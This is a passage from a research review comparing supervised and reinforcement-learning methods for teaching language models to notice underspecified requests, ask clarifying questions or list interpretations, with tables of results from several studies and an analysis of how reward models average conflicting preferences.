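A companion study, *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026), trained a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on maths dialogues alone. With a teacher's feedback, the trained model solved 37.0% of competitive programming problems, compared with 33.3% for the original model and 32.8% after single-turn RL on maths. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain results of this kind, because when the researchers checked teachers' messages in their evaluations of several leading models, they found the solution in only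 about 0.3% of cases.

Extra attempts are a more serious alternative explanation. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) gave models ten attempts at Omni-MATH problems. Between the first and tenth attempts, accuracy rose by 20.7 points with no feedback and by 36.9 points with the best available teacher. More than half of what looks like learning from a teacher may therefore come from trying again.

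Cook and colleagues gave all their models the same number of turns, so extra attempts alone can't explain why the dialogue-trained student did better. But dialogue training might have made the student better at varying its attempts. In an example from Klissarov and colleagues, the original Gemini twice repeated a wrong answer after precise corrections. A model that merely tried a different answer would have had a better chance of being right.

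There is some evidence that the students used what the teacher told them. Cook and colleagues measured the probability a model assigned to the correct answer after each of the teacher's messages. This probability rose steadily for a student trained on successful dialogues but showed no clear trend for the original model.

### Complete problems in training, incomplete ones in the test

Cook and colleagues then tested the maths-trained students on Laban and Hayashi's maths and coding problems. The table shows the percentage solved, with 95% confidence margins for the trained models' scores on problems given in pieces.

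| Test | Original model | Single-turn RL | Dialogues, SFT | Dialogues, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, complete | 92.0 | 94.4 | 93.2 | 94.1 |
| Maths, in pieces | 62.7 | 63.7 ± 2 | 67.1 ± 2 | 69.9 ± 1 |
| Code, complete | 76.3 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| Code, in pieces | 51.5 | 51.6 ± 2 | 53.0 ± 3 | 54.8 ± 2 |

Training on complete problems improved performance on incomplete ones, but only when the training took place in dialogue. Single-turn RL raised scores on complete maths problems as much as dialogue training did, yet made almost no difference when similar problems were given in pieces. This is evidence against the idea that models need ambiguous requests in training to learn to handle ambiguity.

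Dialogue training with RL closed only about a quarter of the original model's performance gap between complete and divided maths problems, and about 13% of the gap in code. It did clearly better than single-turn RL in maths, but the error margins for the two methods overlap in code.

The skill that transferred may also have been narrower than intent inference. In training, the student gives an answer, receives new information and revises. The divided problems reward the same sequence, and Laban and Hayashi found that sticking to early answers was one of the main failures. A student could improve on these problems by learning to abandon a wrong answer, without getting better at noticing that a request is incomplete.

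Tasks that require a model to seek information provide a stricter test. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on eliciting a user's preferences rose from 29.3 to 32.5 after training on maths dialogues, but fell to 27.4 after single-turn RL. Its score on Twenty Questions rose from about 92 to 95.5 after the same dialogue training. These gains fit the idea that practice at getting information is what matters, but they are small, and Klissarov and colleagues report no error margins. Training made almost no difference to the model's score on recommending films.

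### Teaching the student to ask

Dialogue training alone taught students to ask questions only slowly. Cook and colleagues therefore added an earlier stage of SFT, which they call Q-priming. While generating dialogues for this stage, they sometimes replaced a wrong answer with a question. The probability of doing so on turn *t* was

$$P(t)=0.75^{\,t}$$

The chance of a question is 75% on the first turn, 56% on the second and 32% on the fourth, so the student model practised asking mostly at the start. To make the questions useful, the researchers showed the student its failed attempt and the teacher's private knowledge, and prompted it to write an informative question. The student trained on dialogues containing these questions before RL.

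Students with Q-priming kept asking questions throughout RL and solved more Omni-MATH problems than students whose SFT dialogues had no added questions. On the divided problems, the student that went through both stages was over five times as likely as the original model to ask a clarifying question, and it made far fewer premature attempts.

That comparison combines the effects of Q-priming and dialogue training. It also doesn't show that the student asked because it noticed something missing. Omni-MATH problems are complete, so the student had learned to ask for help with problems it couldn't solve. A student that asks often will ask more clarifying questions whether or not it can tell a problem it can't solve from a request that leaves something out.

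### Training on problems with missing information

In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models directly on the divided problems and found that the models didn't learn to wait for the missing pieces. This suggests that ambiguity in the request isn't enough to teach this.

Training used RL on maths and coding problems divided across several turns. In one version, the model earned a reward only for a correct final answer. In the others, some dialogues ended before the user had revealed everything, and in those dialogues the model earned the reward for declining to answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B. The middle column gives accuracy on divided problems as a percentage of accuracy on the bulleted lists. The last column shows how often the model declined to answer when a piece of the problem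 was still missing.

| Training | Accuracy kept in conversation | Correctly declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 10% of dialogues reward declining | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% of dialogues reward declining | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 50% of dialogues reward declining | 27.4 | 92.8 |

When rewarded only for correct answers, the model got better at solving problems given in pieces and worse at recognising when it couldn't solve them yet. Every divided dialogue in its training began with missing information, but the model wasn't penalised for guessing early. Rewarding it for declining in 10% of dialogues improved both measures. At 50%, it declined so readily that it solved far fewer problems. What the model learned about missing information therefore depended heavily on the reward.

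Chen, Wu and Leskovec (*Found in Conversation*, 2026) separated learning to wait from learning to use the information once it arrives. They first used SFT to train models to put off answering, or ask for a missing detail, until the last piece came. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on divided maths problems from 44.7% to 55.6%. They then trained the model in the conversation to match the final-answer predictions the original model made from the bulleted list. The score rose to 71.7%, about the same as the original model's 71.5% on the list.

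The second stage added more than the first, although both versions of the model had the same information by the time they answered. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and that the problem is behavioural. The result supports the existing-ability position, since the original model supplied every target answer. But four simpler methods, including instructing the models to wait, helped little or made things worse, so a developer may not be able to fix the problem with a prompt.

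Across five models, this training closed 75–100% of the gap on maths, compared with about a quarter for Cook and colleagues' training on complete problems. Training on incomplete problems may therefore work much better. But the comparison is rough because the models and training methods differed, and Chen and colleagues took their training problems from the same source as the test problems.

### How training sets the weight of repeated evidence

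A model that receives information in pieces also has to judge how much each piece adds. Complaints about a full disk on three different days are probably stronger evidence that a user wants files deleted than one complaint pasted into three messages. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) tested whether training teaches this distinction in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*.

The models were small two-layer transformers trained to work out whether a prompt called for addition, subtraction or multiplication modulo 17. The only worked example was 0 and 0 giving 0, which fits all three operations, so the models had to rely on instructions, represented as short lists of numbers. Each instruction pointed to the right operation with probability 0.65 and to each of the other two with probability 0.175.

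A prompt had *N* places for instructions, filled by *K* different instructions, each copied equally often. The researchers compared prompts whose instructions favoured subtraction with otherwise identical prompts whose instructions favoured addition. They measured the difference *C* in the model's log-odds of subtraction over addition, and fitted

$$C=a+b_N N+b_K K$$

Here *b<sub>K</sub>* is the effect of one more distinct instruction, and *b<sub>N</sub>* is the effect of one more place filled with a copy.

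| Instructions in each training prompt | *b<sub>K</sub>* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One instruction, copied to every place | 0.00003 | −0.000002 to 0.00006 |
| Several instructions, each copied | 0.00033 | 0.00021 to 0.00045 |
| A separately drawn instruction in every place | 0.00123 | 0.00096 to 0.00152 |

Copied instructions had no detectable effect in any of the three groups. Distinct instructions had a larger effect when training had included more independent ones. The worked examples were equally ambiguous in every group, so the difference came from how the pieces of evidence were related.

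The effects are extremely small, though. An ideal learner would add 2 ln(0.65/0.175), or about 2.6, to *C* for each independent instruction. At the highest fitted rate, going from one distinct instruction to 64 changes the odds by only about 8%. The experiment shows that correlations in the training data affect how a model weighs evidence, but these models didn't weigh it well.

A simulated user may repeat one stock phrase throughout a dialogue. A model trained on such dialogues could learn to discount later remarks, even when real users add something new.

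### A possible reconciliation

AmbiBench seems to contradict the result for social meta-learning. When Tamkin and colleagues removed the ambiguity from their training prompts, the gain on new features disappeared. Cook and colleagues trained their students on problems without such ambiguity, and the students still improved on incomplete problems.

One untested interpretation is that both set-ups make the reward depend on information the model lacks at the start. Labelled examples supply this information in AmbiBench, and the teacher supplies it in social meta-learning. A vague request creates this dependence, but so does a clear problem that is too hard for the model to solve alone.

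The AmbiBench control counts against the simplest form of this interpretation. Its prompts also let the model learn from the examples what the letters X and Y stood for, but the model learned nothing that carried over. A narrower version fits better, namely that ambiguity teaches when later evidence can overturn a reasonable first guess, as it can in both successful set-ups. An AmbiBench sentence can rule out an explanation that fitted every earlier one, and a teacher can show that a plausible solution is wrong. In the control prompts, only one feature varied, so there was no rival explanation to rule out.

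Even this version explains only why a model would learn to use new information. Later evidence could overturn the early guesses of Li and colleagues' model, yet the model became less willing to wait for that evidence. To teach a model to wait or ask, training must also reward those choices more than a premature guess.

### The experiment that would settle it

No study described here varied the ambiguity of the request and the presence of a dialogue separately while keeping everything else the same. That would require four versions of one training set, built from the same problems and used to train the same starting model.

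| | Single turn | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete request** | The model answers once | A teacher comments on failed attempts |
| **Incomplete request** | The prompt also contains the evidence that settles the request | A simulated user holds that evidence and answers questions |

The two versions with incomplete requests should contain the same evidence, so they differ only in whether the model has to obtain it. All four versions need equal amounts of training, measured by both the amount of generated text and the number of problems. A fifth version, in which the teacher only tells the student to try again, would show how much of any gain comes from repeated attempts.

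Every model would then take the same tests on unfamiliar tasks. Some requests would be complete, some would be ambiguous but come with evidence that shows what the user wants, and some would require the model to ask a clarifying question.

If missing information does the teaching, both versions in the bottom row should beat those above them, including on tests where the model can't ask anything. If practice at getting information does it, both dialogue versions should beat the single-turn ones, and removing details from the requests should add little. If training teaches only narrow patterns, each model should improve mainly on tests that resemble its own training. The two ingredients might also work only in combination, which researchers could measure as

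$$(S_{\text{incomplete, dialogue}}-S_{\text{incomplete, single}})-(S_{\text{complete, dialogue}}-S_{\text{complete, single}})$$

where *S* is the test score. This comparison needs more training runs than the existing studies used. With a margin of ±2 points on each score, as in many of Cook and colleagues' results from three runs, the margin on the combined figure is about ±4 points, which is larger than the whole gain they found in code.

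## How far the learned behaviour carries over, and whether the training method decides it

Nobody has run that comparison, but several teams have trained models on underspecified requests and then tested them on new ones. Some trained the same model with both SFT and RL, and RL usually did better. The evidence that RL teaches a general skill and SFT teaches narrow patterns is weaker than it looks, because most of these comparisons changed the data, the reward or the form of the response along with the method.

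### Training a model to list the possible readings

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained models to give several interpretations of a request in one response instead of asking a clarifying question. Suppose someone asks a jobs database to "Show the required experience for the best-paid role", and the database lists both minimum and preferred years of experience. The person might want either figure or both. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives up to five interpretations, each with its own answer.

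Their method, IntentRL, needs training data that lists the acceptable answers to each question, but it doesn't need written interpretations. The reward depends on whether the question is ambiguous:

$$R_{\text{ambiguous}}=\frac{\text{acceptable answers the model found}}{\text{all acceptable answers}}\qquad R_{\text{clear}}=\frac{\text{1 if the right answer is listed, otherwise 0}}{\text{number of answers listed}}$$

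The first reward is recall and the second is precision. The jobs question has three acceptable answers. A model that gives the minimum and the preferred years as separate answers, but not an answer with both, earns 2/3. Adding two wrong answers wouldn't change its score. On a clear question, the right answer earns 1 by itself and 1/3 alongside two wrong ones.

These rewards make the mix of training questions very important. Suppose a model sees two plausible readings of every question and can't tell which questions are ambiguous. Let *p* be the share that are ambiguous, and suppose that its preferred reading is always right when the question is clear. Its average rewards are

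$$\text{list both: } p+\frac{1-p}{2}=\frac{1+p}{2}\qquad\qquad \text{list one: } \frac{p}{2}+(1-p)=1-\frac{p}{2}$$

Listing both is better when *p* is above one half. Ambiguous questions made up only 30% of the training data in Ambrosia, the text-to-SQL dataset, and 11% in Abg-CoQA, a set of conversations about short passages. Saparina and Lapata repeated them until they made up 75%.

Without this rebalancing, RL mostly taught Qwen3 4B, a small open model, to give one answer. On Ambrosia, the model found every acceptable answer to 9.2% of ambiguous questions, compared with 74.1% with rebalancing. On Abg-CoQA, the figures were 15.5% and 61.0%. The calculation is simplified, but it predicts the direction of both changes.

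Rebalancing also lowered precision on clear questions in Abg-CoQA, from 82.1% for the model trained without it to 40.7%. About six in ten of the answers the rebalanced model listed were wrong or redundant, and the untrained model had scored almost the same, at 40.6%. RL with rebalancing made the right answer more likely to appear in the list but didn't make the list more selective. In one published example, "his" in "What is his name?" could refer to a woman's husband or her son. The trained model listed the husband three times, the son once, and "Unknown" once.

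### From one set of databases to another

To test transfer, Saparina and Lapata took models trained on Ambrosia and ran them on AmbiQT, a different text-to-SQL dataset. The table shows full coverage, the percentage of ambiguous questions for which Qwen3 4B found every acceptable answer.

| Response format | Training | Ambrosia | AmbiQT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretations and answers | None | 3.8 | 9.3 |
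| Interpretations and answers | SFT | 58.8 | 9.1 |
| Interpretations and answers | RL | 74.1 | 49.1 |
| Answers only | None | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Answers only | SFT | 66.4 | 21.9 |

With interpretations, the SFT model lost all of its advantage on the new dataset, while the RL model kept more than half of its gain. Saparina and Lapata conclude that the SFT model learned Ambrosia's database structures and common query templates, and the RL model learned general reasoning about ambiguity.

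The last two rows weaken the contrast. SFT kept about a quarter of its gain when it trained the model to give answers without interpretations. Even with interpretations, SFT raised the share of acceptable answers the model found on AmbiQT from 20.5% to 32.9%, and precision from 27.2% to 51.4%. SFT evidently helped the model write correct queries for unfamiliar databases, but not find every reading of a question.

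Besides their training objectives, the two methods also differed in whether the model reasoned before answering. The RL version did, but the SFT version did not, because the datasets contain no example reasoning for it to imitate. Reasoning alone can make a large difference. When Saparina and Lapata prompted the untrained model on Abg-CoQA to list answers, removing the instruction to reason lowered full coverage from 35.8% to 14.6%.

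AmbiQT is only moderately far from Ambrosia. Its databases come from the real world and are more complex, but the task is still to write SQL. Both datasets also include words that could refer to either of two columns, such as "experience" in Ambrosia, or "ids" in AmbiQT when students have both an admission number and a roll number. AmbiQT also contains less familiar problems, such as whether to calculate an average or use one already stored in the database. Results for each kind of problem would have helped show whether RL taught the model to do more than check for similar columns, but the paper gives only the total.

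As used here, AmbiQT also contains only ambiguous questions. A model that listed several readings of every question would do well on it, so the test can't show whether the trained model recognises ambiguity in unfamiliar databases. The model's precision of 58.2% suggests that it wasn't listing readings at random. Saparina and Lapata trained separate models on SQL and on conversations but didn't test either model on the other task, which would have been a much stronger test of a general skill.

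### When SFT makes questions worse

*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that SFT could make a model worse at gathering information. The study used writing tasks from professionals in 25 fields, such as planning maths lessons for a Year 2 class. The model saw the objective and the background facts, but not the recommended procedure or the required contents of the document. It could ask a simulated user up to five questions. GPT-4o then wrote the document, and a judge model scored the share of requirements the document met.

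| Model asking the questions | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | SFT on synthetic conversations | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | RL with a simulated user | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | None | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | SFT on synthetic conversations | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | Preference training on questions from human meetings | 0.57 |

The synthetic conversations may be the problem. The model that wrote them could see the hidden procedure and requirements, so it may have written questions that would occur only to someone who already knows the answers. Imitating those questions wouldn't teach a model to notice for itself what information is missing. Such questions can still be useful. Cook and colleagues also used private knowledge to write questions for Q-priming, but they followed it with RL.

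Huang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on questions from transcripts of human meetings, using direct preference optimisation, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse responses. The result suggests that better data can help even without RL. However, they changed both the data and the method, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

The RL reward may also have taught a narrower skill than finding what a request leaves out. The model earned one point for each question whose answer would draw on at least one hidden sentence, so a broad question could earn as much as a precise one. Every task also hid the same two things, so a model could do well by always asking how to do the work and what the document should contain.

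The published examples fit this explanation. In the maths-lesson example, the RL-trained model asked "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework" and added details about adapting to students. The simulated user can answer because it has the recommended procedure. A teacher who had asked for the plan might reply that they wanted the model to work that out.

The gain from RL was larger in the humanities (from 0.45 to 0.71) and social science (0.65 to 0.83) than in technology (0.48 to 0.53). But Huang and colleagues used a single benchmark and reported no test that left a whole field out of training. They also did not hide other parts of the task, such as the facts or the objective. The result therefore supports RL as a way to learn this task but provides little evidence about transfer.

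### Rewarding the decision to ask

RL doesn't necessarily teach a model to ask questions. Li, Wu and Meng showed this in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) by removing parts of the reward from their method, CIGAsk. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. One question asks for an "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019.

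The model earns a reward for how closely its final answer matches the correct one, plus two rewards for its questions. The first measures how much the simulated user's reply *u* helps a frozen copy of the model predict the correct answer *y*\*:

$$\text{gain}=\log P(y^*\mid h,u)-\log P(y^*\mid h)$$

where *h* is the conversation up to and including the model's question. Asking "Which period are you asking about?" gets a useful reply and a positive gain. Asking for "more context" gets a restatement of the original question, which adds almost nothing.

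The second reward depends on a label that marks each question as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 if it asks for clarification when the question is ambiguous. It loses 0.3 if it fails to ask when the question is ambiguous or asks when it is clear. It gets no bonus for answering a clear question directly.

| Training | Asked when ambiguous (%) | Asked when clear (%) | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
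| SFT only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.581 |
| RL, answer reward only | 8.7 | 3.5 | 0.683 |
| RL, answer reward and information gain | 17.1 | 3.6 | 0.736 |
| RL, answer reward and ambiguity bonus | 76.3 | 16.7 | 0.744 |
| RL, all three rewards | 87.3 | 26.0 | 0.795 |

When rewarded only for answers, the RL-trained model hardly asked more often than the SFT model. Most of the increase in asking came from the bonus, which requires someone to label every training question. The SFT baseline was trained on only about 1,300 conversations for 84 steps, so it doesn't show that SFT can't teach a model when to ask.

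The full method also led to many needless questions. Asking about 26% of clear questions may sound acceptable, but only 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous. If that share holds in the test set, the rates for all questions are

$$\text{needed: }0.16\times 87.3\%\approx 14\%\qquad\qquad \text{needless: }0.84\times 26.0\%\approx 22\%$$

So about three in five of the model's clarifying questions were unnecessary. When Li and colleagues applied the same training to Gemma 2 9B, it asked for clarification on about 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones. Over-asking therefore also depends a lot on the starting model, though each result comes from a single training run and some of the difference may be chance.

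Li and colleagues write that the method "transfers across datasets". For Abg-CoQA and AmbigNQ, a set of general-knowledge questions, they trained the model again on each dataset with almost the same settings. This shows that the training recipe works on more than one dataset, but it doesn't test whether the learned behaviour transfers to a dataset the model wasn't trained on.

In one test on unfamiliar data, the trained model asked for clarification on 5.6% of questions in TriviaQA and 9.4% in NQ Open, two sets of factual questions, and its direct answers were as accurate as the original model's. This shows that it hadn't learned to question everything, but not that it got better at resolving ambiguity, because the test didn't measure whether it asked about the right questions or gave better answers afterwards.

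The model asks for clarification on only 9.4% of NQ Open questions, which might be a failure. NQ Open and AmbigNQ both come from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and Li and colleagues count 79% of the AmbigNQ questions as ambiguous. If the share in NQ Open is similar, the model fails to ask about most of the ambiguous questions.

### Vague and precise requests for a coding agent

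Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, tested transfer between related coding tasks. Their training framework, PPP, uses RL to reward the agent for completing the task, asking questions that are easy for the user to answer, and following the user's preferences about questions. The agent loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require research. It gets a bonus of 0.05 if all its questions are easy.

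Sun and colleagues trained an agent, based on the 36-billion-parameter Seed-OSS model, to find which functions in a program need changing. A language model had shortened most of the training requests to make them vague. The researchers then tested the agent on the harder task of fixing the program. On 100 vague requests, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.1 to 1.8.

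There is evidence that the habit of asking carries over to a related task, but the evidence for better results is weaker. With 100 requests, a difference of seven percentage points is only about one standard error if the two sets of results are independent. On the original, precise requests, success fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%.

After training, the agent asked for clarification on all vague requests in the function-finding task, up from 50%, but still seldom asked when the request was precise. Sun and colleagues interpret this as the agent learning to recognise ambiguity.

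The vague coding requests averaged 11.4 words and the precise ones 193.8, so an agent could tell them apart almost perfectly by length alone.

Sun and colleagues also report that the agent followed eight kinds of user preference absent from training. These concern the form of its questions, and include writing in Italian, using only capital letters, avoiding commas, including a joke and using JSON, a structured data format. Following such rules is useful, but it isn't evidence that a model can infer a goal the user left unsaid.

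Part of this result may also come from preserving an ability the model already had. When Sun and colleagues trained an agent without the reward for following preferences, its score on the JSON rule fell from about 1.0 to 0.3. The starting model could already follow this rule, and training on other goals made it mostly stop, as the existing-ability position predicts.

Adding penalties and bonuses to the reward for task success mainly changed how the agent interacted with the user. In preliminary experiments without them, the agent asked 4.65 questions per task, of which 51% were good by Sun and colleagues' measure. With them, it asked 1.10 questions per task, of which 93% were good. Its accuracy in finding functions was about the same with the task-success reward alone (56.8 on a 100-point scale) as with all three rewards (56.3).

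### Supervised training that carried over

SFT sometimes works on new data. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) used it to train small models to decide whether a user's latest question needs clarification. The training data, ClariEdge, has 967 ambiguous questions, 1,800 obviously clear ones and 742 that look ambiguous but aren't. For example, "When are the services of this division available?" looks vague, but the user has already said they work in the Northeast division.

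The original data covered Wikipedia, technical documentation, finance and government. The researchers then tested one model, Granite 4.0 micro, on conversations about banking and telecommunications. The table compares the percentage of questions it classified correctly after training with the percentages for the same model and GPT-5.6 Sol when given only a prompt.

| Test questions | Granite, trained | Granite, prompted | GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted |
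|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, all | 92.6 | 54.8 | 61.7 |
| Banking, clear but vague-looking | 93.1 | 77.8 | 29.2 |
| Telecommunications, all | 90.2 | 54.5 | 63.4 |
| Telecommunications, clear but vague-looking | 89.3 | 74.7 | 38.7 |

The trained model classified 92.4% of questions correctly in the original subject areas, and its accuracy was almost as high on new ones. This result is more convincing because some questions only looked vague, and a model that asked for clarification whenever it saw a phrase like "this division" would get them wrong. He and his co-authors conclude that the skill is "task-general rather than domain-specific".

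This is true if the task is to decide which of several named things a user means. But every ambiguous question in the new tests was of that kind, and the same team created the training and test questions by the same process. The model may therefore have learned that team's standard for what needs clarification. When two of the researchers independently checked 80 examples, they disagreed on four, all among the 20 vague-looking questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores could partly reflect a different standard for borderline cases.

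The data may also contain cues that have nothing to do with ambiguity. In about half of the original examples, the model saw retrieved documents as well as the conversation. It classified 99.0% of the test questions correctly with documents, compared with 85.6% without them. The set with documents had no clear questions that looked vague, so the model didn't have to make the hardest distinction. Annotators had also written many of that set's ambiguous questions and added them to existing conversations, while the clear questions came from ordinary conversations, so a model could have learned to recognise the difference in phrasing.

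The most informative result comes from changing the data while keeping SFT. When He and colleagues removed the vague-looking clear questions from training, accuracy on such questions fell from 87.3% to 35.4%, while accuracy on ambiguous ones rose from 84.6% to 97.1%. The model had become much more willing to ask. The training set was also smaller, but that alone is unlikely to explain changes in opposite directions. SFT taught the model to use the context when the data included these clear questions, but mostly taught it to react to vague wording when they were removed.

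In banking, the trained model was better than GPT-4o at recognising when to ask a question, but worse at asking it. It identified 69 of the 79 ambiguous questions, compared with 42 for GPT-4o. When GPT-4o did ask, it listed the possible meanings more accurately, scoring 89.8 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 81.6 for the trained model.

### When RL adds nothing

The clearest case in which SFT matches RL comes from Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*. They adapted shopping conversations in which a user might ask "What size is that jacket?" when several jackets are in view. The model can ask about details such as brand, price or position before choosing an item. Its average reward is

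$$\bar r=(2\times\text{accuracy}-1)-0.1\,\bar q$$

where *q̄* is the average number of questions. The untrained Qwen 2.5 7B earned 0.486, less than a model that never asked (0.584), because it tended to ask about things like adding an item to the basket.

In SFT, the model learned to imitate an ideal questioner that is given the right item. At each turn, the questioner asks about the detail that best divides the remaining candidates, and it stops when only one is left. The trained model scored 0.938, asking about every ambiguous request and none of the clear ones.

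Khebour and Krishnaswamy then started RL from this model. ArCHer, an RL method for multi-turn conversations, lowered the average reward to 0.918. A second method, GRPO, didn't improve the reward either, and in one of five runs the model stopped asking a second question even when it needed one. Their own method, BACE, kept the SFT model's questions and answers but trained a separate component to choose between asking and answering. It reached 0.940, practically the same as SFT.

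RL had little to improve because the ideal questioner was already close to the best strategy for this reward. The task was also easier than a real conversation. The model received a list of candidates, and a clear request came with only one, so the model could decide whether to ask by counting the candidates.

An open-ended request has no such list, and perfect demonstrations for it are hard to write. RL has an advantage because it needs only a way to score the result. It can also adapt if the penalty for asking rises, while Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out that a model trained to imitate the ideal questioner behaves the same whatever the penalty.

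### Where the studies fall on the scale

The next table places these studies on the transfer scale introduced earlier. Gains are relative to the same model before training, except where the table gives only the trained model's behaviour.

| Study and method | Training data | Test data | Step reached | Result | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saparina and Lapata, RL | Ambiguous database questions | Another database dataset | New dataset | Full coverage 9.3% → 49.1% | Clear questions; conversations |
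| Saparina and Lapata, SFT | Same | Same | New dataset | 9.3% → 9.1% | SFT with reasoning |
| Huang and colleagues, RL | Writing tasks with two parts hidden | Tasks from the same benchmark | New items | Score 0.50 → 0.65 | A new field; other hidden parts |
| Li and colleagues, RL | Financial questions | General-knowledge questions | New domain, restraint only | Asked about 5.6% and 9.4% | Whether it asked when needed |
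| Sun and colleagues, RL | Finding code to change | Fixing the code | Related new task | Success 29% → about 36% | Long vague requests; short complete ones |
| He and colleagues, SFT | Questions in four subject areas | Banking and telecommunications | New domain | Accuracy 55% → 93% and 90% | Other kinds of missing information |
| Khebour and Krishnaswamy, SFT | Shopping conversations | More from the same dataset | New items | Reward 0.486 → 0.938 | Any other dataset |

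For ambiguous questions, the furthest transfer that clearly worked came from SFT, in ClariEdge's move to banking and telecommunications. RL's best result is transfer to a new dataset for the task it was trained on, but that task is harder than ClariEdge's because the model has to produce every interpretation of the question and a working query for each. The two results aren't directly comparable, but they do rule out the simple claim that RL transfers and SFT doesn't.

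None of these studies separately tests a kind of missing information that was absent from training. Some of AmbiQT's questions may involve one, but the results group them with questions that resemble the training examples. A developer therefore can't conclude that a model trained to notice a missing year will also notice that a user hasn't specified what "clean up" means.

### Objective, data or reward

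The training objective itself could plausibly make RL transfer better. SFT trains a model to reproduce the exact query in the dataset, including details of style that don't affect the result, while Saparina and Lapata's RL training rewarded any query that returned the right result. SFT therefore put more pressure on the model to learn Ambrosia's templates. The learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the model, was also 40 times higher in their SFT run than in their RL run. That may have overwritten more of what the model already knew.

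But the distinction between the objective and the data is less sharp than it seems. If *y* is a response that the model π produces and *R*(*y*) is its reward, the basic RL update follows

$$\nabla\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

The SFT update for an example *y* is ∇ log π(*y*). When the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, basic RL makes the same update on the model's own correct responses, collecting new responses as the model changes. Practical methods such as GRPO also discourage the worse responses. Part of RL's advantage could therefore come from training on examples the model could have produced itself, which don't require it to copy someone else's style or use information it doesn't have.

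Alignment with perceived ambiguity (APA), an older supervised method, also used the model itself to choose training examples. In *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite each question more precisely, measured how much this reduced the model's uncertainty, and trained it to ask for clarification where the reduction was large. They reported that APA did better than training on human labels of ambiguity, especially on unfamiliar datasets.

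The choice of reward and the mix of examples can matter as much as the choice between SFT and RL. On Ambrosia, switching from SFT to RL raised full coverage by about 15 percentage points, while rebalancing the RL data raised it by about 65. In CIGAsk, adding rewards for questions increased the rate of asking about ambiguous requests tenfold. Both results are on familiar data. Sun and colleagues' test on new preferences shows that changing only the reward can affect transfer, but it concerned the form of the agent's questions, not what users wanted.

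A fairer comparison would run SFT on the model's own correct responses, including its reasoning, with the same questions and the same mix of ambiguous and clear cases as RL used. If this model did about as well on AmbiQT as the RL model, the source of the examples would explain most of the difference. If it still fell to 9%, the case for RL itself would be much stronger.

In Cook and colleagues' experiments with social meta-learning, SFT on the student's own successful dialogues achieved more than half of RL's gain on divided maths problems, though the margins of error leave the exact share uncertain.

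## What preference data teaches when people want different things

IntentRL and CIGAsk both need training data with the ambiguous questions labeled. Preference data, which developers use much more widely, seldom has these labels or shows why the rater wanted the response. Someone checking a fact and someone revising for an exam can type the same question but prefer different answers.

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that human raters comparing two responses agree only about 65% of the time, and attributes some of the disagreement to details missing from the prompt. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such details *hidden context*, meaning information that affects a rater's choice but is never given to the model that learns from that choice.

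### How a reward model averages over people

Developers often use preference data to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the language model to write responses that score well. Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers response *a* to response *b*:

$$P(a\succ b)=\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

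Suppose 60% of users want a brief answer to a question and 40% want a detailed one, and everyone chooses accordingly. If *d* is the brief answer's score minus the detailed answer's score, the average training loss is

$$L(d)=-0.6\ln\sigma(d)-0.4\ln\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

The loss is lowest when σ(*d*) = 0.6, so *d* = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A language model that maximises this reward gives everyone the brief answer, so 40% of users get the wrong one every time.

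In practice, developers also penalise the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. If the penalty has strength β and the model originally gave both answers equally often, the odds of a brief answer become 1.5<sup>1/β</sup>. With β = 0.1, about 98% of answers are brief. With β = 1, 60% are brief, but the model chooses which users get them at random, so it disappoints 48% of users, compared with 40% if it always answered briefly. Neither setting rewards the model for finding out which answer a particular user wants.

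The gap would also be 0.41 if all users were alike and each chose the brief answer 60% of the time. A reward model trained on this pair can't distinguish the two populations, although inferring the user's intent would help only when users differ. Pooled preference data is therefore a case of unsettled supervision, and training on it produces a default.

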